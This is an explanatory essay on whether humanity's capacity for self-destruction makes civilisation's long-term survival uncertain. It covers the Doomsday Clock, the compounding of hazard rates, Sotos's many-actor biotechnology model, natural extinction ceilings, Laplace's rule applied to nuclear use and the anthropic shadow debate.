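# Whether Humanity's Power to Destroy Itself Makes the Long-Term Survival of Civilisation Uncertain

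## What it would mean for civilisation not to last

Researchers who study the long-term survival of civilisation ask how long people will go on living in societies with industry and science, and what might stop them. The subject is young. Plagues, eruptions and famines have killed great numbers of people throughout history, but before 1945 nobody had a weapon that might bring down human society everywhere at once. The atomic bomb introduced that danger, and hydrogen bombs, the burning of fossil fuels and the engineering of microbes have since added to it. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that a species with such powers will sooner or later wreck its own civilisation, deliberately or by accident. Others answer that societies notice the dangers they create and act on them, and that they have done so fairly well since 1945.

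### What counts as an ending

People use "the end of civilisation" to describe different events. A *technological civilisation* is a society that sustains industry, science and long-distance communication. A *collapse* is a rapid, lasting loss of population, organisation and technical capacity, in one society or worldwide. A collapse is *unrecoverable* if industrial civilisation never returns. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

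*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several reasons for not focusing only on extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is that it will die out early. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, that need not be a disaster. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) allows for this by counting as human any civilisation that descends from the present population, whoever or whatever runs it. Some outcomes that leave people alive would also be about as bad as extinction. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia among these, which would be an existential catastrophe even though civilisation would last, permanently, in some terrible form.

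Suppose a war kills half of humanity, roughly four billion people, while governments, power stations and universities keep working across much of the world. Definitions of a global catastrophe vary; ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of ten million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population. This war would far exceed both and would be the worst event in recorded history. Yet about as many people would remain as were alive in the mid-1970s, when the world had plenty of industry and science. The comparison somewhat understates the survivors' difficulties, since they would live among ruins and broken supply lines, and some countries might well collapse. But technological civilisation would still exist, because the case assumes working states.

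Suppose instead that a few million people survive some disaster, live by subsistence farming, and never industrialise again. Greaves lists nearly this case among the outcomes that extinction-only definitions miss. The survivors' descendants might go on for hundreds of thousands of years, and might not be unhappy, but civilisation would not have lasted. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible. The permanent return to subsistence meets both conditions, unlike the war.

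The word "irreversible" is hard to apply, because someone living two centuries after the disaster could not know whether industry would return in the next thousand years. Greaves discusses a similar problem, a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. She thinks the takeover is still an existential catastrophe despite that small chance of escape, since what matters is how much probability has moved from very good futures to very bad ones. By the same reasoning, a collapse with a 1% chance of recovery should be classed with the unrecoverable ones. A collapse with an even chance of recovery is harder to classify, and much of the disagreement about nuclear war and pandemics is about such cases.

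### A century, ten thousand years, a million years

Whether civilisation will last depends on the period in question. A century is within the lifetime of some children born today. Ten thousand years is about the time since people began to farm. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has used perhaps a third of that. Industrial society has existed for less than three centuries, so even one more century is long compared with its history.

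Whether civilisation will last could easily be answered "probably yes" for a century and "probably no" for a million years. A risk too small to worry about in any single year can become large over thousands of years, and different dangers matter at different timescales. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions as large as that of Toba, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. At least one is quite likely over a million years, but someone planning for the next hundred can nearly ignore them. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are the main dangers of the coming century, but nobody knows whether they will matter in the year 12,000.

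How much a recovery matters also depends on the timescale. If the world collapsed in 2080 and rebuilt its industry by 4000, civilisation would have failed to last the century, but the gap would hardly show on a graph covering a million years. This is why Russell and Einstein, whose manifesto is discussed below, could call the obliteration of great cities a minor disaster.

Demographers and economists mostly study the next few decades, where they can extrapolate from trends. Baum and colleagues compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. They also doubt that civilisation could stay much as it is into the distant future, even if nothing goes wrong. The society of the year one million might be unrecognisable to people today, so a forecast for it can't simply extend one for 2100, and any confident figure deserves suspicion.

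### How the worry arose

The worry began among the people who built the bomb. In June 1945 the physicists Leo Szilard and James Franck, with other Manhattan Project scientists, urged the US government, without success, to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* recounts that after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some of the same scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to tell the public what they had made.

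The hydrogen bomb made people fear for the human species, not only for cities. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as his most celebrated broadcast. A joint statement, the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), followed in July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died a few months before its release. The manifesto distinguishes two kinds of loss. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries. But a war with many hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", because radioactive dust would drift far beyond the targets and kill most people slowly.

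Some of Russell and Einstein's reasoning has held up better than the rest. Researchers now give less weight to fallout than to soot from burning cities, which could block sunlight and ruin harvests, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly. But Russell and Einstein were careful not to overstate their claim. The experts they had consulted said that nobody could rule out the worst outcome, but none called it certain. Roughly the same is still true of several of the dangers. Pugwash's account of the *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* directly links the statement to a 1957 conference of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and to the international meetings that grew out of it.

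In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan changed what people thought was at stake by arguing that human extinction would be far worse than its death toll, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same argument a year later. Discussion of extinction declined after the Cold War ended. *The precipice* attributes this to people having treated the subject as part of the debate about nuclear war, so they discussed it less once that danger shrank.

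The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in its present sense in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees published a book that shifted attention from bombs to science and technology more broadly, including laboratory accidents and unintended side effects. Ord's 2020 book brought the dangers together and estimated their likelihood. He argues that humanity has gained "the power to destroy ourselves, without the wisdom to ensure we won't". The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, who spent seven years on a history of more than 400 societies, told the journalist Carrington (2025), in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, that he is pessimistic about the future but optimistic about people.

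### The Doomsday Clock

Most of the public associates this worry with one symbol, the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published it since 1947. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973, and a board has decided since then. The board now has 18 experts, who meet twice a year and announce a setting each January. The Bulletin set the clock to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons. It set the clock to seventeen minutes in 1991, when the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals.

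On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock four seconds forward, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the reasons. Three conflicts in 2025 involved nuclear powers: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June. China was adding warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was days from expiring. Carbon dioxide in the air had reached 150% of its preindustrial level, and the board called national responses to climate change "profoundly destructive". It also cited "mirror life", hypothetical synthetic microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which might escape the natural controls on bacteria and spread through every ecosystem. Its other concerns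 were artificial intelligence, weaker public health services in the United States, and the rise of nationalistic autocracies, which it regards more as an obstacle to dealing with the other threats than as a threat in itself.

The Clock's setting of 85 seconds is not a probability, because a probability attaches to a defined event over a stated period, and the Clock has neither. Midnight originally meant a nuclear exchange, but since 2007 the Bulletin has included climate change, and its former director Rachel Bronson concedes that a clear "before and after midnight" is much harder to picture there. No formula converts warheads and temperatures into seconds. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the first setting, seven minutes, because "it looked good to my eye". Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* cites this in a fair complaint about false precision. The New Statesman (2023)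 objects that the Clock has never been set further than seventeen minutes from midnight, so it always signals alarm.

Benedict (2017), who had run the Bulletin for a decade, agrees with part of this. She writes in *The Doomsday Clockwork* that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool", and likens the board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the patient and comes to a judgement. The Clock does not always track danger. The hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the nearest the superpowers came to nuclear war, because the editors knew too little about it at the time. They moved back to twelve minutes to midnight in 1963, after Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a test ban. The Clock is better read as a considered opinion on how well governments are handling the dangers. On that reading the recent run is striking, because every move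 since 2010 has been forward, whereas Benedict could say in 2017 that the hands had moved back almost as often as forward.

### The argument in four premises

Behind the Clock and the books there is a fairly simple argument for doubting that civilisation will last. It has four premises:

1. Humanity has means that could end its civilisation.
2. In each period there is some chance that they do.
3. That chance does not fall close to zero.
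4. A persistent chance adds up.

If all four claims are true, then survival over a long enough time is unlikely. Few people dispute that a persistent chance of disaster adds up, since that is arithmetic. The claim that humanity has the means to destroy itself is less settled than it looks. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would be hard to bring about, because a disaster would have to reach nearly everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Unrecoverable collapse would take less, though how much less depends on whether survivors could rebuild. "Some chance" can also mean one in a hundred per century or one in a million. Neither figure is cause for despair over a hundred years, but over ten thousand years the first would make disaster more likely than not, while the second would leave it very unlikely.

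Most of the disagreement is about whether the chance of self-destruction will fall. Benedict takes the optimistic view that civilisation has got through the nuclear age because leaders heeded warnings, opened lines of communication with their enemies, signed treaties and cut their arsenals. The fall in the number of nuclear warheads, from more than 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, gives her argument some support. Russell and Einstein expected any future world war to be nuclear and thought that promises not to use hydrogen bombs would be broken once fighting began. They thought only abolishing war would bring lasting safety. Governments still fight wars and keep nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

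This could be learning, luck, or some of each. In 1995 Russian forces mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to strike the United States. The episode came four years after the Doomsday Clock's most hopeful setting, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* lists it as a close call. Governments can also unlearn, as when New START expired with no successor in place. Learning usually works by trial and error, which is little help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

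People do sometimes act before a disaster, however. Biologists warned against mirror life in 2024, before anyone had made it, but just over a year later the Bulletin complained that governments still had no plan. The optimists can be right about the long run only if warnings like the biologists' lead to action with each new technology. A few good decades would not be enough, because the argument holds if the danger returns.

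## How a small yearly risk adds up over centuries

People can easily misjudge how fast a persistent chance of disaster adds up, especially when nobody knows how large the chance is. The *hazard rate* is the probability that civilisation ends in a given year or century if it has lasted until then. Compounding the hazard rate over time gives the *survival probability*, the chance that civilisation lasts to a given date.

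### A rate that never changes

Suppose the hazard rate is p per century. Civilisation gets through one century with probability 1 − p. If it does, it faces the same risk again, so its chance of getting through two centuries is (1 − p) × (1 − p). Its chance of getting through t centuries is

S = (1 − p)^t

The formula also works in years if p is a yearly chance. Ord's 2020 book puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 1 in 6. Ord does not expect that rate to continue, but if it did, the chance of survival would drop to one half after about 380 years. The table compares this rate with lower ones.

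| Constant hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Time until the chance is one half | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 per century | 83% | 380 years | 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 90% | 690 years | 1 in 22,000 | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 per century | 99% | 6,900 years | 37% | practically nil |
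| 1 in 10,000 per century | 99.99% | 690,000 years | 99% | 37% |

Small differences in the risk per century greatly change the chance of long-term survival. Reducing the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100 per century cuts it about seventeenfold, but multiplies the chance of lasting 10,000 years by about 30 million. An estimate of the risk that was wrong by a factor of ten would be quite good by the standards of this subject, yet nearly useless for predicting whether civilisation will last that long. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000 per century.

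The rate of 1 in 1,000 per year comes from the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, which used it to allow for the possibility that future people will not exist. It amounts to a risk of roughly 10% per century, which *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts as plausible but depressing. However, the same rate leaves less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and the essay rejects both that figure and the one for 10,000 years as far too low.

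Bunn (2026) argues in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of nuclear war adds up. Over a thousand years, it makes at least one such war about 63% likely. But a nuclear war need not end civilisation, so the yearly risk to civilisation is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that the war would end civilisation. If one nuclear war in ten did so, Bunn's figure would imply a risk of about 1% per century.

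Because risk compounds, a reduction in existential risk that sounds very modest can require the risk per century to be extremely low. Nick Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a hundred million lives, given how many people might live over the next billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that Bostrom's figure refers to the risk over the whole billion years, whereas people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries would require a constant risk below about two in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, though his formula yields 1.8.) That is around a hundred thousand times lower than a risk of 1 in 6 per century.

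### A rate that rises or falls

No one has a good reason to think the hazard rate will stay the same for thousands of years. If it varies, the survival probability is the product of the separate chances: (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃), and so on. For small risks, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of all the risks. In continuous time the relation is exact:

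S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the total hazard up to time t, or the area under a graph of the hazard rate. The order of the risks doesn't affect the chance of surviving the whole period. If one century carries a 1 in 6 risk and the others are perfectly safe, that chance is 83% whether the dangerous century comes first or last.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this relation to ask whether civilisation could avoid self-destruction forever. It has a chance only if the total of all future hazard is finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, adds up to an infinite total over endless time. Freezing technology at its present level would therefore not protect civilisation permanently if present technology carries some risk.

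A risk that falls every century can still make catastrophe almost certain in the long run if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and halves every century after that. The risks over all future centuries add up to a finite total, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 70%. Now suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 7 the next, then 1 in 8, and so on. This risk also falls towards zero, but the chance of getting through N centuries is 5/(N + 5), which is about 5% after 10,000 years and 0.05% after a million, and keeps shrinking towards zero.

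Survival "for ever" is an idealisation, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters. The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to any long but limited period. Civilisation is likely to survive the period only if the total hazard over it stays small.

### Not knowing the rate

All the figures so far assume the rate is known. *Extinction risk and longtermism* attributes the strange results of the Stern rate to this assumption, because compounding a single constant rate is right only for someone who is sure of that rate.

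Suppose the risk of civilisation ending never changes, but is equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000 per century. Civilisation would almost certainly end within 10,000 years at the higher risk, but would have a 99% chance of lasting that long at the lower one. Its overall chance of survival is the average of the two survival probabilities, about 50%. Averaging the risks first, to about 1 in 12 per century, and then compounding gives a survival chance of about 0.02%, which is wrong because civilisation doesn't face a 1 in 12 risk in either case.

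Not knowing the rate therefore leaves long-term survival uncertain, whereas assuming a single middling rate would make it look hopeless. The 50% mostly reflects doubt about which rate already applies, because survival is nearly assured under one and nearly impossible under the other. Over a long period, the probability of survival comes close to the probability that the rate is low. Someone who gives the low rate only a 1% chance of being true should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 1%. That is still low, but it is some 800,000 times higher than the figure for 1 in 6 alone. The main weakness is that the answer depends almost entirely on how plausible someone finds the low rate to begin with, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

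The result also depends on the unknown rate staying the same over time. Suppose instead that each century has a separate, even chance of being dangerous or safe, depending on who is in power and what has just been invented. About fifty of the next hundred centuries would then be dangerous, and the chance of surviving them all would be 0.02%. In that case, compounding the average risk is correct. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore more reassuring if the danger depends on something lasting, such as how hard it is to destroy an industrial society, than if it depends on circumstances that keep changing.

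If the rate does persist, each century of survival is evidence that it is low. Civilisations facing a 1 in 6 risk would mostly be gone after ten centuries, while nearly all those facing 1 in 10,000 would remain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these figures for the example:

| Centuries survived | Probability that the rate is 1 in 6 | Chance of disaster in the next century |
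|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 45% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

A small yearly risk that civilisation destroys itself adds up to little over one century, but over twenty it makes destruction almost certain. Philosophers dispute whether survivors can apply this reasoning to their own past, since nobody would be left to record their civilisation's destruction.

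The estimated risk in the table falls, although the real risk does not. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, compares this to watching an atom of a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The longer the atom goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, even though its real chance of decaying in any given year has not changed. The Lindy effect is the general pattern that things with longer pasts tend to have longer futures.

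His main case allows a whole range of rates. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum K, the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), which shrinks far more slowly than the survival chance under any one fixed rate. If K is 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 6%. Compounding a fixed risk of 1 in 12 per century, the middle of the range, again gives about 0.02%. The estimated hazard eventually falls roughly as 1/t, so after a hundred centuries it would be about 1% per century.

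Ord finds that the pattern holds even if the true hazard is rising, as long as it rises no faster than some power of time and its overall scale is uncertain in the same way. The pattern disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. It also fades eventually if the rate is certain to exceed some minimum. In the two-rate example that minimum is 1 in 10,000 per century, and over ten million years even this rate reduces the chance of survival to about 1 in 44,000. Civilisation has a realistic chance of lasting that long only if the rate could be extremely close to zero.

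Thorstad's requirement for surviving a billion years, a risk of roughly two in a million per century, holds if the rate is known and constant. But someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the risk is permanently below one in a billion per century should give humanity about a 1% chance of lasting that long. Thorstad acknowledges a similar possibility, that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, but mostly sets it aside. He is still right to warn that moving the world from a high rate to a tiny one would be an immense achievement, however small the change in the total looks.

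### Sotos's model of many actors

A hazard rate on its own doesn't show where the danger comes from. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds one out of two quantities. E is the number of actors, whether people, groups or states, who could end civilisation. P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, through malice, folly or accident. If civilisation is to last y years, every actor must refrain in every year, so the survival probability is

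C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(EP) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Civilisation could then have a median lifespan of 1,000 years if each leader's yearly chance of destroying it stayed below about 1 in 2,900. Sotos, a physician, worries that biotechnology will raise E enormously. To estimate roughly how many people might acquire the skills, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million authors' names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He does not suggest that all these people could make a weapon today, but he imagines a future in which hospitals everywhere employ staff, perhaps a million in all, to write tailor-made viruses for cancer patients.

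Sotos's main example has a million actors, each with a one in a billion chance per year of destroying civilisation. Multiplying E by P gives a combined risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the same as the Stern rate. Sotos's contribution is to show how a million people, nearly all of them harmless, could produce that rate. The median survival time is only about 700 years, and there is a 1% chance of disaster within the first ten. After 56,000 years only one such civilisation in 10^24 would remain, which Sotos offers as an explanation for the absence of detectable aliens.

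Sotos openly states the model's strong assumptions, including that the actors behave independently. This is close to the most pessimistic assumption for a given P, because if attacks come in clusters, more years pass without one. A million people who only ever acted together would count as a single actor. But a war or a fanatical movement might make many people more dangerous at once, and then the value of P would be wrong.

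Holding E and P constant is harder to defend. By Sotos's own formula, if the number of actors grew by 2% a year, the median in his example would drop from 700 years to about 135. Better defences could have the opposite effect. If it took a century to develop and deploy protection against every such weapon, civilisation would have a 90% chance of surviving until then, and this hazard would then end. Sotos doubts that defences will catch up so completely, since each new pathogen might need its own remedy, manufactured in billions of doses and distributed before the disease took hold. That doubt is reasonable for the next few decades, but assuming that vulnerability will stay unchanged for 56,000 years requires much more confidence.

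Sotos also assumes that the first attack always succeeds. If only one in ten attacks succeeded, and nobody learned from the failures, the median lifespan of civilisation would be 7,000 years. He contrasts his model with one Cooper published in 2013, in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million yearly chance of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. In Cooper's model, humanity lasts an average of 8,000 years before its population falls below 4,000. For the same number of people and the same yearly chance, Sotos's formula gives a median of six hours.

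Most of that gap comes from what counts as an ending. As Sotos describes Cooper's set-up, there would be nearly three releases a day at the start, and the population would crash until so few people were left that releases became rare. With births adding 2% a year, the population would level off at a few hundred thousand. Because each release kills only part of the population, the species lasts the 8,000 years in this model, but for most of that time it would be a small remnant that could hardly sustain industry and science.

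A civilisation might recover even from a successful attack. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years in which societies can collapse and recover. Across these futures, civilisation is technologically active for between about 38% and 100% of its lifespan. The results are most sensitive to how fast a society uses up its resources and how much it regains after a collapse, and Sotos's model includes neither factor. The range depends on which futures Blanco and colleagues chose to simulate, so it does not show how likely any of them is.

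Sotos claims that any spread in P around its average would lower the chance of survival further, which would make his figures a best case. This is true of differences between actors. If two actors each have a 10% chance of ending civilisation this year, it survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other none, the average is the same but survival falls to 80%. With very small chances the effect almost vanishes. In the 700-year example, concentrating all the danger in one person would shorten the median survival time by about four months. Sotos illustrates his claim with someone certain to attack, for whom P is 1, but adding that person to a million others would raise the average P about a thousandfold as well as widening the spread.

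Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share has the opposite effect and makes long survival more likely. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion, which keeps the average at one in a billion. The median survival time rises from about 700 years to about 1,160, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from 1 in 22,000 to 18%. This happens because, as in the two-rate example, the worlds with a low P survive long after the others have gone. Nobody can measure how likely a trained biologist is to destroy the world, so this uncertainty is large, and Sotos is wrong to treat his figures as the best case.

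The chance of surviving several kinds of danger also depends on whether their risks are linked. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assumes that the threats are independent and that the fraction of civilisations surviving each one is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The chance of surviving one threat is then one half, and the chance of surviving ten is 1 in 1,024, before accounting for the fact that humanity has survived so far. If the same unknown fraction applied to all ten, the chance would be 1 in 11. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics probably share some causes, such as poor cooperation between rival governments, but not others, so the right figure on these assumptions would presumably lie between the two.

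## What past survival and expert forecasts can show

No worldwide technological civilisation has ended yet, so researchers cannot calculate the hazard rate for civilisation by counting past endings and have to estimate it indirectly. For old dangers such as volcanic eruptions, they can look at how long people have survived them. There is only a short record for nuclear weapons and almost no record for engineered microbes, so estimates of those dangers depend mostly on judgement.

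### What 2,000 centuries of survival rule out

*Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, eruptions and diseases for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use that record to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which gives a species a probability e^(−μt) of surviving t years, and compare how well different rates fit humanity's long survival. Humanity would have had about one chance in 485 million of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, compared with an 82% chance at 1 in a million per year. Its survival is therefore very strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

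Past survival can't completely rule out any extinction rate, so the upper limit depends on how much confidence one wants. Humanity would have a one in ten chance of lasting 200,000 years at a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 87,000, and a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are modestly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000, and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. These limits are roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 140 per century. If the record covers the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the limit at modest confidence falls to 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century.

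Other evidence fits these figures. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material are more frequent, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they evidently don't each kill everybody, since people in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after the eruption of Toba. If every such eruption did, the extinction risk would be far above the 1 in 87,000 ceiling.

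We can't infer much about the risk to civilisation from an upper limit on the risk of human extinction. The people who survived Toba had no harvests, ports or power stations to lose, so their survival doesn't show whether modern farming and trade would survive an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. If eruptions that large come every 17,000 years on average, the next century has about a 0.6% chance of one.

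The ceiling also covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It doesn't cover the risk from nuclear weapons, which didn't exist for almost all of humanity's 2,000 centuries. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, the same method excludes, at modest confidence, only rates above 2.8% per year. A rate just under that would give civilisation about a 94% chance of ending within a century. Survival since 1945 is therefore good evidence only against an almost immediate end to civilisation.

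Some dangers are partly natural and partly modern, such as a new disease that arises naturally and then spreads by air travel. If such diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on natural extinction risk implies that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times using their limit for the whole genus Homo. This is a useful check on claims about natural pandemics, but it doesn't apply to a designed virus.

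Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower figure would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the highest ceiling on the annual risk from natural causes. This comparison depends on Kennedy's impression and an assumed fraction, so it can only illustrate how easily a modern danger could exceed natural ones.

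### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

For the use of nuclear weapons, as opposed to the end of civilisation, there is at least a record to work from. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

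Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every chance of the event from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2%, of nuclear use in the next year. After n years without nuclear use, the chance of getting through the next m years without it is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next century, that is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one use.

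Simply compounding 1.2% over a hundred years would give 70%, but Laplace's estimate falls with each further quiet year.

The estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption, or prior. It is strange to suppose that a nuclear attack every year was once as plausible as one every thousand years. The table shows the estimates under other assumptions.

| Starting assumption | Chance of nuclear use in the next year | Chance in the next century |
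|---|---|---|
| Laplace's: all yearly chances equally plausible | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys's: more weight on chances near 0 and near 100% | 0.6% | 33% |
| Laplace's, but counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use | 2.4% | 80% |
| Laplace's, plus confidence worth another 998 quiet years | 0.09% | 8% |

Statisticians often use the second prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, when they know little beforehand. The last prior suits someone who already has strong reasons, such as a belief in deterrence, to think nuclear use is very rare. Whether 1945 belongs in the count is debatable, because only one country had the bomb then and nobody could retaliate.

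Eighty-one years is too short a record to outweigh any of these priors. If the real chance of catastrophe were 1% per year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for this long. At 0.1% per year, it would have had a 92% chance. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, and anyone who began with a firm opinion can reasonably keep it.

The rule also treats all years as interchangeable, though 1962 and 1992 were very different and the number of nuclear powers has grown from one to nine. It counts only attacks, so it ignores the evidence from close calls. The 55% is best treated as a rough starting point for estimating the chance of nuclear use in a century. It has no direct bearing on the chance that civilisation ends, because a single bomb on a battlefield would count as nuclear use but leave civilisation standing.

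### Whether survivors can trust their own record

All of this reasoning treats survival as evidence of safety. A common objection is that only survivors can look at the record, so they would find a record of survival no matter how dangerous the past had been. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the effect makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented their existence. Their example is an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in each period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, so survivors will find an eruption in only about 1 in 11 past periods. If they used that frequency as their estimate, they would put the chance of an eruption at 9%, when the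 true chance is 50%, about 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it supports the conclusion. The arithmetic shows what survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate, whereas real survivors know what they have found and want to work out the rate.

Suppose there are a million violent planets, where the chance of an eruption is one half per period, and a million quiet ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, nine eruptions in ten kill everyone. After eleven periods, about 540 violent planets and 38,600 quiet ones would have living inhabitants who find exactly one eruption in their past. Those inhabitants should conclude, at odds of about 72 to 1, that they live on a quiet planet. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anybody, because deadly eruptions remove nine-tenths of the one-eruption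 planets of each kind. The frequency that survivors observe is therefore still a fair guide to how often eruptions happen on their planet.

This calculation counts the inhabitants' survival as evidence, and whether it should is disputed. If they instead took their survival for granted and compared only the planets that still had people, about 39% of the violent planets would have a record of exactly one eruption, against 10% of the quiet ones. The record would then favour a violent planet by about four to one.

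Thomas argues that survival counts as evidence by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth and faces no danger herself. She can treat the long survival of life there as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing that he is the human and not the Martian. That knowledge has no bearing on how common deadly eruptions are, so he can use the evidence too. The argument is persuasive, though Thomas concedes that it depends on a contested question about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

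The ceilings on natural extinction risk hold on either view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the bias, and in the simplest model the correction less than doubles their ceilings if intelligent observers can arise early by luck. This is because, if extinction were very likely, most of the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have a short past. The ceilings fail only if a species more or less has to exist for 200,000 years before it develops science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary even if science had to take that long, since surviving such a long period would itself be evidence of a low extinction rate.

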